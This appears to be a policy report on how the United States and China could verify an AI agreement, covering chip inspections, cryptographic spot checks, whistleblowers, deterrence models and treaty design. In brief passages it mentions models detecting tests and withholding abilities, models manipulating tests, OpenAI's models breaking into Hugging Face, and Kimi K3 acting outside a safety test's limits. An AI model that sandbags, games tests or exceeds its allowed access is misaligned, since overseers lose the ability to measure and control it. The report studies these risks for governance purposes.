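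Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in, but they would learn only how many a site had. Governments might refuse to admit them if the chips were next to something secret. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore advises states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. China's inspectors would have more chips to count, since American companies own far more than Chinese companies do.

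Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the Oxford report, points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was switched off, but they could not tell by looking whether a working one was training a model or serving customers.

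Companies' own reports would help inspectors decide what to look for. China, the United States and the European Union already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their systems. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that such reports do not replace outside checks.

Employees know what the chips are doing. In the simplest arrangement, they could report violations in confidence to a body that both governments recognise, and inspectors could interview researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so the number to interview would be manageable. He suggests large rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for their families. The American financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties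 it collects, has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

The value of whistleblowing as a check depends on how many people know the secret and how afraid they are to report it. If 300 people know about a forbidden training run and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will. If fear of prison reduces each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 26 percent.

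China's secrecy law and travel bans make that fear realistic. An American engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a secret project could face prosecution too, unless the agreement and a new law protected him. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready to use but are unsure how effective they would be. That seems right, and such programmes would probably work better in the United States than in China.

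Intelligence agencies would keep spying whatever the agreement allowed, and they might learn of a project that satellites couldn't detect. But a government that catches a violation this way often can't publish its evidence without exposing its source. Other countries then have to take its word, as they do with the accusation that China conducted a nuclear test in 2020.

### Proof that keeps the model secret

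Neither government will let the other read its best models' weights or training code. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes an alternative in which one side runs agreed software on its private data and shows the other the result, along with evidence that the right software ran on the right data.

A check on a training run could combine the cryptographic methods that Harack and colleagues describe with the spot checks that Scher and Thiergart propose:

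1. During the run, the laboratory's computers calculate short strings of characters, called cryptographic commitments, from the code, the data and saved copies of the model. Nobody can work out the files from the strings, but changing a file would produce a different string.
2. The laboratory gives the strings to the inspectors immediately and keeps the files.
3. The inspectors later choose a few stretches of the run at random. The laboratory sends the encrypted files for those stretches to a neutral data centre, which both governments have built and guard together.
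4. Computers there check that the files match the strings. They then repeat the chosen stretches of training to see whether they get the same results.
5. Both governments learn only whether the results matched and whether the run obeyed the rules.

Inspectors could check a laboratory's records by repeating only a small part of the computing. Suppose the laboratory divides its records into 1,000 blocks and falsifies 100 of them. An inspector who repeats the computing for 50 blocks chosen at random has about a 0.5 percent chance of missing all the false ones. If the laboratory falsifies only ten blocks, that chance rises to about 60 percent, though ten blocks would also hide much less computing.

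Scher and Thiergart call the next step compute accounting. A site with 30,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available in 100 days. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 2.8 million of those, the chips could have performed at most 7×10^24 operations in the remaining 200,000, at the speed in the earlier example. That is 7 percent of the cap, so the site can't have broken it alone. But fifteen such sites could have broken it together if the developer could train one model well across them. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will soon be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would need to add up the unexplained time across a whole country.

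Parts of this system exist. Recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it and can certify which program ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this technology can already support checks on less sensitive work at a limited scale. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Nobody has built the neutral data centre. Baker and colleagues say that detecting data designed to fool the repeated calculations is an unsolved problem.

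Some Chinese scholars support this approach. Dong argues that China and the United States are wrong to try to rebuild trust before cooperating. He would start by building verification systems, including records that reveal any tampering. He thinks these systems must be as adversarial as those in arms control and assume that states might cheat. Dong does not speak for the Chinese government. American supporters of verification make much the same argument.

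### Infrastructure in and around the chips

Developers could also build the checks into the data centre. For example, a chip could log its own activity and release a summary showing whether the work matched what the owner declared. In principle, this would give inspectors the clearest view.

One side usually designed the chip, which makes it hard for the other to trust a monitoring feature built into it. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing could not be sure that an American monitoring feature did nothing else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, at a time when American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location. Washington would be just as suspicious of monitoring features designed by Huawei. New features would also take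 several years to reach a large share of the world's chips.

Devices outside the chip look more promising. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, and a sealed computer compares it with the work the owner declared. Power meters show whether the chips did more work than the records show. Neither government has to see the data, because the sealed computer can report only the discrepancies. These devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory where each could watch the other.

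Researchers disagree about how soon such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think designing and installing them might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expected one version, a secure processor attached to each chip, to take up to two years to design and test. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a network-level method that would identify everything entering and leaving a group of chips. This method would not need a processor that both sides trust, which is probably the hardest component for China and the United States to agree on.

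A cruder method is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters. One full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model is about two terabytes, whereas a page of text is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could serve customers but would be very inefficient at training a large model together. Inspectors would need to watch the cables but not see any code. Better methods of training over slow connections would make the limit less effective.

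Each side could also check roughly where the other's chips are. A server in a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the delay before the chip replies sets a maximum distance, since signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report from the think tank IAPS, presents this as a new but non-invasive way to enforce export controls, and suggests that experience with it could later support an AI treaty. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip.

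Using export controls as the trial would make technical sense, but it might convince Beijing that verification is another tool for containing China. Washington is also not well prepared to run the trial. IAPS says the American export control agency struggles with its existing checks because its budget is small and its technology is outdated.

The rest of this equipment is in small trials. Amodo describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses network taps and repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo sells hardware engineering and wants more money for this research. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes both the failures and the successes. Lucid's arrangement is a good one because a method tested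 only by its inventor would not reassure a rival government.

A rack holds a few dozen chips, but the run in the example uses 29,000. The largest AI developers, at least, seem to want this gap closed. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all of them asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

### What remains hard to check

Research on better algorithms may be the most serious weakness in any limit on compute. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips, the number in one standard server, for about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

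Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, though, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using. Inspectors could catch some forbidden research at that stage by using software to check the training code at large data centres for unfamiliar methods. Scher also guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most companies, investors and scientists obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it would not apply to a government that ordered the research itself. AI systems that can do the research would make a secret project even harder to detect, since it would need chips but very few scientists who might talk.

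Small military systems are hard to check for another reason. Two drones can look identical while one waits for a human order and the other picks its own targets, and no army will show a rival the software that determines which it does. Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules for AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. Neither government could therefore do much to check the promise Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

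Testing a finished model can prove that it has a capability, but a failed test doesn't prove that it lacks one. If a model doesn't explain how to make a nerve agent, the testers may have asked badly, or the model may have detected the test and withheld the answer. Scher says that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Testing would still be useful during a pause, because a sudden unexplained improvement in a country's models would be a reason to look for secret research.

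Open-weight models remove some of these difficulties, because outsiders can retrain them to bring out hidden abilities. Testers also know exactly which model they have, which is hard to confirm with closed models because a laboratory could submit one model for testing and use another.

This makes Chinese developers easier to check than American ones, since Beijing has no equivalent way to examine the weights of Claude or GPT. If Beijing restricts the release of its best models, as it has reportedly considered, Washington will lose this way of checking them.

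Published weights still reveal little about how a company trained the model. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3×10^24 operations for training. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published model file, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's figure for the number of tokens. They also can't tell from the file whether the company has kept a stronger model for itself.

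Nobody can recall published weights, so after an alarming test result people could only prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model can attack. A treaty that relied on testing would therefore have to require the tests before publication, when outsiders don't yet have the weights and would still need the developer's cooperation. Publishing a model that could do AI research would also make inspectors' work harder, because secret projects anywhere could run it on unmonitored chips.

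### Is verification impossible?

McGuire claims that nobody could verify an AI agreement, and R Street claims that honest research looks just like cheating. Both claims are true of some promises but not others.

| Claim to check | Possible now? | Possible after several years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| A declared data centre is switched off | Yes, with inspectors | Yes |
| The declared chips are still there | Yes, with visits and cameras | Yes, perhaps remotely |
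| There is no hidden data centre above 10 megawatts | Mostly, but less so against deliberate concealment | Better, if governments track new chips |
| A working data centre has not exceeded a training cap | Not without access to secrets | Probably |
| The model in use is the one that passed the tests | Partly | Probably |
| A model has no dangerous abilities | No | Doubtful |
| Nobody is working on better algorithms | No | Only in part |
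| A weapon never chooses its own targets | Hardly ever | In few cases |

R Street is right about small-scale research and, for now, nearly right about operating data centres, since training and ordinary use look much alike from outside. It is wrong about the number of chips in a building and whether they are on. McGuire's statement is too broad because he does not distinguish a cap on the largest training runs from a ban on dangerous research.

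The forecasts in the last column come mostly from people who work on verification and want it to succeed. Harack and colleagues did make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about secrecy, algorithms and training across many sites, and still judged that inspectors could check compliance with rules for data centres within about five years. But their estimate, made in July 2025, assumes a serious effort by governments, and there was little sign of one in the first 16 months. The trials so far cover a few racks.

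The most drastic agreement, shutting down data centres, would be the easiest to check. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors can have a site shut down completely when every other method leaves doubt, and a data centre without power can't train anything. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. New verification tools would let the data centres reopen. More than a billion people now use AI, and until those tools work, the two governments would have to give up much of that ordinary use to be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model.

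## How much checking would make an agreement worth keeping?

No inspection system will catch every violation, but a government still has reason to keep an agreement as long as it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain.

Suppose that secret cheating brings a government a gain of G if nobody detects it and a loss of L if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, the government can expect to gain (1 − p) × G and to lose p × L. Cheating therefore stops paying when

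p > G ÷ (G + L)

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 300, the threshold is 25 percent. If the loss is only 50, the threshold rises to 67 percent. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for fairly weak inspections.

Repeated inspections also make detection more likely. Inspectors with a 10 percent chance of finding a violation each quarter have a 57 percent chance of finding it within two years. That would deter a government that stood to lose 300 if caught, but not one that stood to lose 50.

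Different methods combine in the same way. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of check, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. Three independent checks that each had a 10 percent chance of catching a violation in a given quarter would together have a 27 percent chance. But a cheat would look for a way to defeat several checks at once, such as putting the whole project in a hidden building, away from every camera and sensor at the declared sites.

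Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can put a reliable number on p. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the smallest hidden site investigators could find depends on how well the agencies combine their methods, which is hard to judge from public information. A potential cheat also has to guess p, and that guess determines whether it is deterred. Washington might therefore prevent more cheating by showing Beijing some of what it can detect, though Beijing would also learn what to hide.

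### Where the simple model fails

Under the formula, cheating is very hard to deter when the prize is enormous. If a secret training run was expected to bring lasting military dominance, worth 10,000 on the same scale, a penalty of 300 would deter cheating only if the chance of detection exceeded 97 percent, which no inspection system can achieve. But a lead is worth that much only if its owner can control the AI and use the lead before the rival catches up.

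Timing matters as much as the odds of detection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. In the main example, each country values the pause at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it fails, so keeping the pause is the better choice when cheating has more than about a 32 percent chance of failing.

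At that threshold, a cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cheating would bring no net gain on average, which an economist can call deterrence, but a defence minister would probably want better odds. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring.

Detection also has to come early enough for the other country to respond. Gan's follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. Meanwhile, both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A cheat that starts later in the pause therefore catches up faster:

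| Months into the pause | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Chance of detection in that time, at 10 percent a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 34 percent |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 26 percent |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 18 percent |

The same inspectors would deter cheating at the start of the pause but not a year later. The governments could pay for more inspections, but in Gan's example the expense outweighs the benefit of the pause after about 19 months, or almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. That point comes at 11 months if the honest country needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm. Slower growth in computing power would also help, which is a good reason for an agreement to limit new chips as well as training runs.

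Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. Chinese models may also be less than six months behind, since one recent comparison put the gap at about three months. If so, there would probably be less time to respond.

### Would anyone punish a cheat?

The American strategist Fred Iklé saw this problem before most arms control treaties existed. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. A year later he doubted that world opinion would supply those consequences, because "memory is so short", as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

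Iklé also thought that merely restoring the military situation that would have existed without the agreement was too weak a punishment. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted the injured country to go further, even though this would mean spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

For AI, restoring the old situation would mean resuming the race. That would hurt a government that valued the pause, but not one that had joined only to slow its rival. The threat to resume it may also be hard to believe. In one version of Gan's model, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the honest country would rather stay paused than join it, and a cheat would know this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made racing less dangerous.

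Penalties that don't endanger the country imposing them would be more credible. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and the loss of shared AI benefits. They also mention cyberattacks and physical attacks, which could start a war between nuclear powers. Sanctions are safer but would hurt American companies too, and Washington has often relaxed chip restrictions for commercial reasons.

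False alarms are another danger. If the monitoring wrongly flags an honest country in 2 percent of quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 33 percent. Suppose Washington thought there was a 10 percent chance that China was cheating, and the monitoring flagged cheating in 10 percent of the quarters in which it occurred. An alarm should then raise Washington's estimate to only 36 percent. China would still more likely be innocent, but most presidents would find that hard to explain to Congress.

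Other countries might not believe an accusation even if it is correct. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. The Clinton administration failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

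Baker and colleagues propose responding to suspicious findings in steps. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks at the suspect site. If doubts remained, they could have the chips there paused or impose a partial penalty. This would stop one faulty sensor from wrecking a treaty, but each step uses up some of the time left to respond. If a cheat needs only six months, the whole sequence would have to be finished within weeks.

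Governments would also need to know whether a company that violated the agreement had acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring each government to report violations on its own territory, since it should notice them before foreign inspectors do. Reporting a laboratory that had exceeded a cap would be evidence of China's good faith, but if China said nothing, the other side could reasonably suspect that the Chinese government was involved.

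### What each kind of agreement asks of trust

An incident channel requires the least checking. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings to agree on definitions, exchange information, arrange warnings and review incidents. They model these meetings on the talks the two countries' militaries hold about safety at sea. The channel Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is a looser version of this.

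In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose making the warnings voluntary and running the channel through civilian agencies, which they expect to suffer less from political disputes. They note that a call on the existing defence telephone line requires 48 hours' notice. Calls on the main Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

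A dishonest government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction, and the honest one might delay its response. The honest government's own reports could also reveal some of its weaknesses. But neither government would give up any AI capability, so neither would lose much if the other lied.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did, and they would meet to compare methods. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan expects American officials to learn from these meetings whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, though not whether they will act on it.

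A dishonest partner could take the safety methods and share nothing in return. It might also use a test for a dangerous ability as a guide to building that ability. Sheehan would accept some leakage. He thinks a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is probably worth sharing even with an adversary. The larger weakness is that the approach doesn't require anyone to slow down, and Sheehan concedes that it might not be enough.

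Wagman's agreed warning signs, which would oblige developers to slow down, require more trust. They include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself and increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. IST's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a method, drawn from decades of practice in intelligence agencies, for spotting early signs of lost control.

A cheating country would hide the signs and keep working while its honest rival paused, and the rival could lose several months of progress each time. Most of these signs also appear inside a laboratory, so an honest company that reported them would bring a pause on itself, and a less honest one could stop measuring them. Independent evaluators inside the companies would help, but Wagman points out that they wouldn't solve the problem between rival governments.

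MIRI's proposal is the most demanding. Scher and colleagues propose halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, with the United States and China in charge of enforcing it. They admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose secrets and that everyone would forgo useful AI.

Countries that complied with this proposal would not be advancing their AI, so a country that cheated successfully could gain more than under any of the other proposals. But MIRI believes that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including its builders. A government that shared this belief would see no gain in cheating and would need little watching, so the inspections are mainly for governments that signed without being convinced.

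| Proposal | What each side must trust | What a cheat could gain | What the honest side could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | That most messages are true | Cover for an attack or an accident | Time to respond, and some facts about its weaknesses |
| Parallel safety work | Very little | Free methods, a few of which improve capability | A little of its technical lead |
| Warning signs | That the other side's laboratories report honestly | Months of progress during a rival's pause | The same months |
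| Inspected halt | That inspectors would find a secret project in time | Possibly a decisive lead | Its security, as well as secrets and income |

The proposals that need the least trust also do the least to slow dangerous development, but they are the most that many experienced diplomats expect. In a poll reported in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues rated only two of twelve possible topics, one of them nuclear risk, as having a better than even chance of progress. Brookings thinks that even the crisis mechanism with agreed red lines suggested by the analyst Paul Triolo is too much to hope for in the next phase.

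Scher and colleagues would therefore build their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. This fits the model, because governments could learn how well the checks work, and how the other side reacts to a false alarm, while there was still little to gain by cheating.

### Who would let the inspectors in?

MIRI's draft shows how much access a strict agreement might require. Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips that together are more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors would be able to travel from an international airport to any of these groups within 12 hours. Before a medium-sized training run, between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to let the treaty's technical staff examine all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

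A Chinese official could therefore delay an American company's permitted work by refusing to sign, and an American official could do the same in China. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices away, but a skilled engineer could still remember a good idea seen during an inspection. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten security. Gan's model leaves out this risk, so it probably makes agreements look easier to sustain than they are.

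The register of chips would also show each military where to strike. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because other countries could more easily disable the chips of a government that broke the agreement. Generals in Beijing and Washington might see it as a reason not to sign. The governments could promise not to attack each other's data centres, but that would be another promise that inspectors could not check.

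Access to Taiwan's chip factories is harder still to arrange, because Beijing does not recognise the island's government. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a possible model. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories without requiring Beijing to treat Taiwan as a state.

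Negotiators may also lack the authority to deliver what they promise. CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it cannot stop a release. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether an American promise about testing would survive the next dispute in Washington.

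Some American experts on AI risks work in places that Chinese officials are unlikely to visit. According to Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. China still has no agency clearly responsible for judging frontier risks, so the two governments would have to decide who represents each of them before their experts could compare results.

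It is also unclear who would run the checks. MIRI's draft creates a technical body under a council of two members, the United States and China. Either country could veto the body's decisions, and both would have to agree before the council took action of its own. The council also approves "challenge inspections" of suspect sites, so this part of the draft seems to let the accused country block an inspection of itself.

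Removing the veto would solve that problem, but neither government is likely to let foreigners overrule it on national security. A better rule might allow refusals but attach consequences to them. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate. An AI agreement could let the other side suspend its own obligations after, say, two weeks without access. Each country's intelligence agencies would also keep watching, as MIRI's draft allows, so neither country would depend entirely on the joint body.

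### Would a wider American lead help?

McGuire would tighten chip controls before seeking a serious agreement, because he expects that China would fear detection and punishment if it were far behind. Gan's model supports part of this argument. A follower that is further behind takes longer to catch up, which gives inspectors more time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, adds 1.3 months to the original 12. Halving how fast it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months, so better protection against theft and distillation could also help.

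But a weaker follower may also have less to gain from an agreement. Gan's main example assumes that an open race would leave each country with an equal share of control over the future. If the leader could expect 60 percent instead, a pause that preserved this advantage would be worth less to the follower. By the simple formula, the follower's detection threshold would rise from 32 to 43 percent. The agreement would remain worthwhile for only about three months, compared with 19 in the main example.

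McGuire's critics worry more about whether Beijing would sign at all. In a column carried by Jewish World Review, Thorbecke wrote that the challenge is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back. According to an essay in China-US Focus, many in China see the American-led approach to AI as an exclusive system of rules and alliances. A new round of chip controls would seem to confirm both suspicions.

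McGuire is mostly concerned with whether China would keep an agreement, and his critics with whether one would be reached at all. Stronger deterrence could improve compliance and still make a successful agreement less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that more pressure raised the chance of compliance from 50 to 80 percent but cut the chance of a signature from 40 to 20 percent. The chance that China would both sign an agreement and keep it would fall from 20 to 16 percent.

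China's record suggests that pressure works best when compliance brings relief. Beijing restricted its nuclear exports when Washington offered trade in return, and its commercial hacking fell while it could still avoid sanctions. McGuire would keep chip controls out of the safety talks, so China would have no assurance that compliance would end the pressure. Selling chips in stages, tied to the inspectors' findings, would provide that assurance.

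Sheehan would also refuse to trade chips for safety work, because he thinks half-hearted work done as a concession to another country won't make AI safe. He is probably right about research, which needs people who want to solve the problem. His objection is weaker for a cap on training, because inspectors can count chips regardless of why a country obeys the cap.

Waiting for a wider lead before negotiating is also dangerous. McGuire calls modern AI models the most powerful hacking weapons ever made and says their capability doubles every four months. At that rate, they would be eight times as capable after a year spent building leverage.

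### What could either side do first?

Either government could send signals before an agreement exists, though only the costly ones would reveal much about its intentions.

- **Publish safety research.** The Center for American Progress wants Washington to share methods for aligning and controlling AI even if Beijing does not reciprocate, because they could make Chinese models safer. This would be useful, but a government that planned to race ahead might do it too, so it is a weak signal.
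- **Explain an American failure.** The Center for American Progress also proposes a technical briefing for Chinese officials on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, with time for questions. Washington would have to discuss a real weakness with a rival.
- **Audit American companies.** An Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028, but Washington could start sooner and publish its secret rules for testing models before release. That would partly answer Chinese state television's demand that any rules bind American companies too.
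- **Report a Chinese failure.** The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended limits of a safety test. Beijing could send Washington a full account through the new incident channel without waiting for a request.
- **Allow tests before release.** Beijing could let a foreign institute examine a leading Chinese model while there was still time to delay it, which would apparently be a first.
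- **Open a working data centre.** Either country could invite the other to try out monitoring equipment at one large site. This would show whether the equipment works, but a cheat could offer a harmless site and hide its real project elsewhere.

Legal protection for whistleblowers would probably be the most convincing measure. Each government could promise not to prosecute anyone who told an agreed international body about a forbidden training run. This would carry little risk for a government that kept the agreement, but one that cheated would have to worry that any engineer, electrician or manager who knew of the project might report it.

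Congress would have to write such an exception into US secrecy laws. Beijing would have to exempt these reports from the duty of secrecy in its National Intelligence Law, which would be a much larger change and therefore stronger evidence. Chinese engineers might still suspect a trap, so Beijing could make the promise more believable by lifting its travel limits on AI researchers and letting their families leave with them.
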